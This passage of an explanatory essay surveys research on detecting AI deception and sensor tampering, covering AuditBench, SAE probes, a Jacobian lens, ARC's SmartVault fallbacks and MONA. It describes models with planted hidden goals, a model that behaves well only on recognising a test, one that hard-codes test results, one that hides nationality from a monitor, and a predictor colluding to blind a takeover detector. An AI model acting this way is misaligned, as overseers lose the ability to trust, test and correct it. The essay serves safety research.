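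These experiments are good evidence that the planted goal influenced the model's answers, but the researchers already knew what the goal was. Marks said that in the game itself, searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to interpretability, and he concluded that people can learn more from training data alone than he had realised. However, this data described the biases outright, which an overseer could not count on if tampering had developed without anyone planting it.

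Questioning a model does not always work either. Sheshadri and colleagues note that in another 2025 game, black-box access, without a model's activations, was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

### Fifty-six models to audit

A single game is weak evidence of which tools work in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench. They planted 14 hidden behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing the model behaving that way. Combining these with two methods of training the models not to confess produced 56 models.

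An AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour. The investigator succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers gave it different tools and ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary questioning | Uses activations? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Many automatically written texts for the model to continue | No | 58.0% |
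| Many automatically varied prompts for the model to write the user's messages | No | 53.2% |
| Many automatically written openings for the model's replies | No | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | No | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | Yes | 22.3% |

Changing activations to promote honesty did badly because the models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which sent the investigator after false leads. Other internal tools did better. The easiest models had learned their behaviour from documents and received the weaker training against confession. On these models, the five internal tools averaged 46.9%, and questioning alone averaged 40.2%. But on models with the stronger training against confession, the tools averaged 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse than questioning alone.

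Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had one clear success. In one of the easier models, which was hostile to AI regulation, the investigator found the behaviour in only 1 of 16 runs by questioning alone, but in 8 when it could also read SAE features, which pointed it towards government and regulation. However, it succeeded in 15 runs when it used automatically written texts or openings, neither of which required access to activations. For models that flattered Anthropic researchers, none of the internal tools helped. It helped to have the model write messages in the user's role, because some of the users it invented said they worked at Anthropic.

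Some failures were the investigator's fault. For example, one model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. SAE features pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable investigators may make better use of such clues. They also warn that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to detect than ones that arise more diffusely.

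AuditBench is better evidence than a few chosen examples because it counts failures across many models. But it tests whether an investigator can discover a general tendency after many conversations, while the SmartVault's owner needs to know why the predictor gave a particular forecast. An investigator could correctly name a model's hidden behaviour without being able to explain that forecast.

### Sparse features against simple probes

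If SAEs find the concepts a network actually uses, a detector built from those concepts might work better on new kinds of input. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested this by trying to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those used in training. Linear probes did better than detectors that used SAE features. Partly because of this result, the team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

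*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, published the same year, also reported discouraging results. SAEs sometimes beat simpler methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of simpler methods did not consistently improve the results. The researchers also used SAEs to find misleading correlations and poor data, but got similar results without them.

Marks objected that the DeepMind experiment tested the wrong thing, because even a perfect list of a network's concepts might not produce a better classifier than a probe that can use all the activations. He thought a fairer test would let people read the features and choose which ones a detector may use. A member of the DeepMind team replied that the size of the gap was a bad sign, and that the decision also reflected other failed applications and known defects, such as missing features.

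The disagreement matters here because Marks thinks interpretability is most valuable when no labelled data can separate the mechanisms. In one of his examples, a model might be reporting either what it thinks is correct (a direct translator) or what the human thinks is correct (a human simulator). He hopes readable features would let an overseer identify and remove the unwanted mechanism without examples that isolate it.

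Marks and his colleagues had tried this on a task in which gender was a misleading clue. They identified gender-related features and removed them from a classifier, without needing data that separated gender from the intended concept. But deleting gendered words from the texts also worked well. Marks accepted that this made the task weaker evidence than he had thought, though he still believed the argument for the approach. A participant in the discussion doubted that suitable data would often be unavailable in practice, given enough effort to create it. But effort alone seems unlikely to supply labels for tampering that nobody can recognise.

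### When a model behaves well because it is being tested

A model can pass a safety test because it would behave well anyway or because it recognises the test. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) uses the Jacobian lens to look for signs of such recognition inside Claude models. The lens turns the activations at one layer into a list of words that those activations make the model more likely to say, now or later.

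To build it, the researchers measure how small changes to a layer's activations affect the model's final activations at the same and later positions in the text. They average these effects over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix *J*. For activations *h*, the lens then gives every word or piece of a word in the model's vocabulary a score:

scores = softmax(*W* · norm(*J* · *h*)),

where norm rescales the result, *W* is the matrix the model already uses to choose its next word, and softmax turns the results into probabilities. Averaging over many prompts is meant to separate a general readiness to mention an idea from the use of that idea in one context.

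In some safety evaluations, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens even when the model did not write them. When the researchers removed the corresponding activation patterns, malicious behaviour that the model had concealed could emerge. This experiment is the closest of these to the diamond in the vault, because the reassuring good behaviour depended on the model recognising a test. The intervention also provides evidence of causation, which the words in the lens alone could not.

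The lens also showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to please biased reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in one disposed to write malicious code. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved even without interruptions, and words such as "honest" appeared in the lens. Removing the patterns for these words undid most of the improvement, which is further evidence that the lens can identify patterns that influence behaviour.

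These demonstrations cover particular models and prompts. An overseer would also need to know how often words like "fake" appear when a model behaves well for other reasons, and how often a model recognises a test when no such words appear. The basic lens covers only concepts that the model can express as a single token, and its readings are mostly meaningless in roughly the first third of the layers.

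The lens also covers only part of what a network does. Anthropic reports that when researchers blocked the patterns the lens reads, Claude could still hold a normal conversation and recall simple facts but lost its more complex reasoning. The lens might therefore expose a model that deliberates about deceiving its overseers but miss a predictor that has learned to forecast a hacked camera's footage as automatically as Claude produces grammatical sentences.

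## What could still work if mechanisms cannot be told apart

If no efficient algorithm can distinguish guarding from tampering, people must rely on some other property of tampering for protection. Christiano's main hope was still an efficient discriminator, but he sketched three fallbacks in his writing for the Alignment Research Center. People might make tampering harder than the honest task. They might make accidental tampering nearly impossible, then look for systems that are trying to tamper. Or it might turn out that any system able to tamper dangerously must know that it is tampering.

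### Making tampering harder than the task

A planner that searches for good footage will mostly find honest plans if faking the footage is harder than guarding the diamond. To keep faking harder, defenders would install many redundant sensors and hire people to attack them. Christiano finds it hard to imagine a human rebellion today that succeeded and left no trace. AI systems could also help design the sensors and find their weaknesses, so AI systems that plan with opaque predictors would be competing against all the other AI systems rather than against unaided people.

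The overseer only has to judge whether the recorded actions and observations *could* result from tampering, not whether a takeover is happening, and can reject anything odd that an honest plan could have avoided. Suppose one in 100 plans with good footage tampers, and a strict judge rejects 99% of those plans along with half of the honest ones. Then only about one in 5,000 accepted plans tampers, but the planner has to produce about twice as many plans. These figures assume that the planner isn't searching for the judge's mistakes.

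A takeover that rewrites the records defeats even a very strict judge. Suppose a plan steals the diamond on Monday, seizes the data centre on Friday and replaces the week's footage. A predictor of the light reaching the camera on Monday would show an empty pedestal, while a predictor of what the archive will eventually contain would show a diamond. If nobody rewrote the archive during training, both predictors fit the training data equally well, and the judge may end up with the second one, which shows a spotless record. Christiano expected even deeper ambiguities about what counts as a sensor reading, which is partly why he preferred methods that don't depend on how the predictor generalises.

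He also still feared that a world would be unstable if only the balance of physical power stopped the most capable AI systems from tampering. But he called this a vague unease and thought that careful study of the actual risks might dispel it.

Good sensors also suit some tasks better than others. Roger and colleagues point out that overseers usually have to judge an action soon after it happens, perhaps within a week, and can measure only concrete outcomes. Such measurements may be enough for a power plant, where sensors can show whether it is generating electricity or just buying and reselling it, but may not be enough for alignment research if people can recognise good work only once someone has solved the whole problem.

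Red teams could test part of this fallback by using the best AI available to attempt both the honest task and the forgery, then comparing the effort each took. Researchers could also rewrite some archives on purpose and check which kind of predictor resulted from training. Neither test would establish what a more capable attacker could do.

### Making accidental tampering impossible

It is much easier to protect a sensor from random actions than from a powerful AI. But a practical system would use a *proposer*, a model that suggests promising plans for the predictor to evaluate, rather than try plans at random. If random plans almost never corrupt the sensors, tampering becomes a serious risk only when the proposer makes it more likely.

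Any competent proposer will do this to some extent, because the skills that help it guard a diamond also help it corrupt a camera. Christiano hopes that people can harden the sensors until general competence is not enough to corrupt them. Suppose a proposer with no tendency to tamper guards the diamond in one plan out of ten and corrupts the camera in one out of a billion. A system that carries out the first plan it finds with good footage will then tamper about once in 100 million searches. A much higher rate would require a proposer that aims to tamper. The overseer would try to detect that aim inside the proposer, even if the predictor contained no usable sign of it.

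The weak step is the assumption that a proposer must tell tampering apart from the honest task in order to aim at it. If a predictor can forecast success without distinguishing the two, a proposer might find successful plans without distinguishing them. For example, it might learn that plans that begin by replacing the camera's software get high ratings, without representing whether the new software improves the picture or fakes it.

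Christiano observed that the primality example does not easily extend to proposers, which suggests that this step may be a different problem. One reason is that a proposer can compute a number's factors in the course of constructing it. If 6*k* + 1, 12*k* + 1 and 18*k* + 1 are all prime, their product is a Carmichael number. For example, *k* = 1 gives 7 × 13 × 19 = 1,729. If a proposer uses this recipe, an overseer could find the factors in its computation and see that the number is composite, even though the number passes the Fermat test. But nobody has shown that every proposer that favours Carmichael numbers must work this way.

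Researchers could study the question in a small artificial world where they can always check what happened. They would train a proposer on forecast footage alone, see whether it learned to tamper, and then train a probe on its activations, using correct labels. If the proposer tampered often and even this probe failed, that would be evidence against the fallback, though a better discriminator might still exist.

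A proposer can also tamper without knowing how, by building another AI and telling it to corrupt the sensors. This plan is so simple that it limits how unlikely accidental tampering can become, however good the sensors are. Christiano treats this as a separate case because, if the second AI has to tamper deliberately, its computation contains an efficient way to recognise tampering. He therefore thinks it plausible that detecting intent works against such agents if and only if it works without them. He also expects close supervision to catch some attempts to delegate tampering, and thinks trusted AI systems could delegate in the same way to defend the sensors. But the overseer has to judge the plan before the second AI exists, so it would have access to that AI's reasoning only to the extent that the predictor represents it.

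### Assuming that a dangerous system knows what it is doing

For his last fallback, Christiano assumes that no system could disempower people if its knowledge of what a human face is were as weak as the Fermat test's knowledge of what a prime is. To use this fallback, researchers would have to define "knowledge" so that dangerous systems have it, design algorithms that detect any tampering the AI knows about, and check that a particular AI understands its situation well enough for those algorithms to work.

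He suggested two rough ways to define knowledge. It could mean a mechanical understanding of the system being predicted, such as how light, lenses and wires produce an image. Researchers would try to prove that a model with this understanding cannot resemble the Fermat test, then monitor whether real models have it. Or knowledge could mean the ability to answer certain questions honestly, and researchers would monitor how hard it is to get those answers. It would be a warning if 1,000 labelled examples were enough to train an accurate reporter for one generation of predictors but the next generation needed 50,000. However, researchers can run this check only on questions whose answers they know.

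Some formal results suggest that competence requires a kind of understanding. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves that any agent that solves a decision task robustly must have learned a causal model of the process that generates its data, regardless of its architecture or training. *General agents contain world models* (2025) suggests recovering such models from agents and using them to debug the agents' behaviour. It also proves that an agent that considers only its immediate reward can be optimal without learning how its actions change the world.

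These theorems make it less likely that a broadly competent system would have no understanding of what it was doing, but they don't provide a way to tell mechanisms apart. A causal model could cover everything the task requires without having a variable for whether the camera footage is misleading. The theorems also concern agents that cope with many changes in their environment, whereas the SmartVault's predictor only forecasts footage.

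Asking a model what it knows could also be misleading. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026), researchers altered the answers of 19 language models while the models were writing them. Surprisal rose after the change in every model, meaning that the model assigned lower probabilities to the text, but almost none reported tampering. When a model did mention the anomaly, it gave an innocent explanation, such as a typo, a joke or a mistake in the user's question. Larger models were not clearly better at noticing. A test based only on the models' replies would have missed the rise in surprisal, although that rise does not show that the models knew someone had tampered with the text.

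The definition of "knows" can also make this fallback empty. If a model "knows" only what an overseer can extract from it, then overseers can by definition detect any tampering the model knows about, and any undetectable tampering counts as tampering the model doesn't know about. The method's safety would then depend entirely on showing that such undetectable cases do not occur.

### Whether unknowing tampering is an alignment failure

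Suppose a predictor correctly forecasts that a plan will produce a picture of a diamond, but the plan steals the diamond and nothing in the predictor represents the theft. The planner chooses the plan because the picture looks good. The system could not report the theft whatever its goals, so one could argue that it made a mistake and is not misaligned.

Christiano would accept that distinction if "knowledge" had a clear definition. He compares the case to an AI that starts a nuclear war the way a similarly competent human would, which he would not call an alignment failure. But as long as the word is vague, he worries that people will use it to dismiss failures they don't understand. Since the label would not change the outcome, he would rather find out whether this can happen and, ideally, rule it out.

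Unknowing tampering also differs from ordinary ignorance. If an unknown physical effect could corrupt the camera and the predictor could not forecast its results, nothing would lead the planner to favor plans that triggered it. In Christiano's case, the forecast of the footage is accurate, so the search selects the tampering plan. Better forecasts of the footage would not necessarily help.

### Taking away the reward for tampering

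Tampering often takes several steps, since a system has to corrupt a sensor before it can profit from the false reading. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, used this to discourage tampering without having to detect it. The name stands for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose actions that maximise the current reward plus expected later rewards:

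*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …,

where γ sets how much later rewards count. MONA trains each action only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer thinks are sensible.

In one test of MONA, an agent on a small grid has to push a box into a hole. It earns 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 for every step. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but an agent that blocks the camera's view can push in two. If the honest route takes 10 steps and the route that blocks the camera takes 25, they score 0.90 and 1.75. Ordinary training credits the move that blocks the camera with the later reward for the second box. Under MONA, the agent only loses 0.01 for that move, unless the overseer approves of it.

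*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the results the original researchers released for neural networks in this test. Ordinary training led to tampering 91.5% of the time. MONA with perfect approval led to none, and the agent did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. When Heath replaced the perfect approval with a learned model, the agent in the best run again never tampered, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath's pilot runs used a few thousand training steps at most, compared with about a million in the original. An agent that rarely achieves anything will also rarely tamper, so the lack of tampering is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

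Approval must also not depend on what actually happens after the action. In another test, a language model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan using only the rewritten text. With ordinary training, it learned to hint at nationality through tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. MONA prevented this. But the hints returned when the approval came from having a fixed copy of the model make the decision and scoring the result.

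This limits what MONA could do for the SmartVault. A planner that picks a whole sequence of actions because its forecast footage looks good is in effect taking a single step, and Farquhar and colleagues say MONA does not prevent single-step tampering. Breaking the plan into smaller steps would help only if people could judge each one without relying on the footage. MONA could also rule out good strategies that no overseer understands. It would struggle to find a move like AlphaGo's "Move 37", which baffled top Go players before they recognised it as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems, where they would improve monitoring first.

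ARC's newer plan is to estimate how often a model causes catastrophes and train it until the estimate is low. This avoids having to judge every output, but it still requires a mathematical standard for good outcomes that distinguishes improving the world from making the user think it has improved. Winer considers this the most neglected part of the agenda.

### Failure in the worst case and failure in practice

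ARC looks for counterexamples so that it can examine many ideas quickly, but it acknowledges that this approach may miss methods that exploit important structure in realistic models. A circuit with two indistinguishable mechanisms would refute a general conjecture without showing that any trained network contains such a circuit. Christiano notes that such an example might interest only theorists, and that people would still have to measure how often methods fail and design ones that degrade gracefully. He thinks the problem could remain manageable for a long time, possibly even with fairly superhuman systems, but this would offer only limited reassurance because improved sensors can still fail abruptly at the end of that period.

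Even an imperfect detector can make honest work a better strategy than tampering. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for good measurements, and honest work produces them half the time. Tampering always produces them, but a detector catches 60% of cases and cancels the reward. Tampering then earns 0.4 points on average and honest work earns 0.5, so training favours honesty. If the task becomes harder and honest work succeeds only 20% of the time, training favours tampering. Roger and colleagues similarly argue that overseers can tolerate some tampering if their detectors learn from it and eventually drive it to zero.

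Training against a detector also rewards whatever the detector misses. Roger and colleagues did not test their detectors under such training. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to compress malicious code so that a scanner won't recognise it. Their loan experiment is ambiguous evidence of the problem. The model avoided a monitor that penalised mentions of nationality, but it still hid nationality in the tone when the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded such mentions. They suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

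Partial detectors are least reassuring when one mistake could be catastrophic. An overseer could run the detector on forecast measurements before allowing an action. Suppose one action in 10,000 is an attempted takeover and the detector misses 1% of attempts at random. The overseer would then allow a takeover about once in a million actions. But if the predictor colluded with the agent so that the detector failed exactly when a takeover began, the overseer would allow every attempt, and the detector's good record on ordinary actions would not have revealed the problem beforehand.
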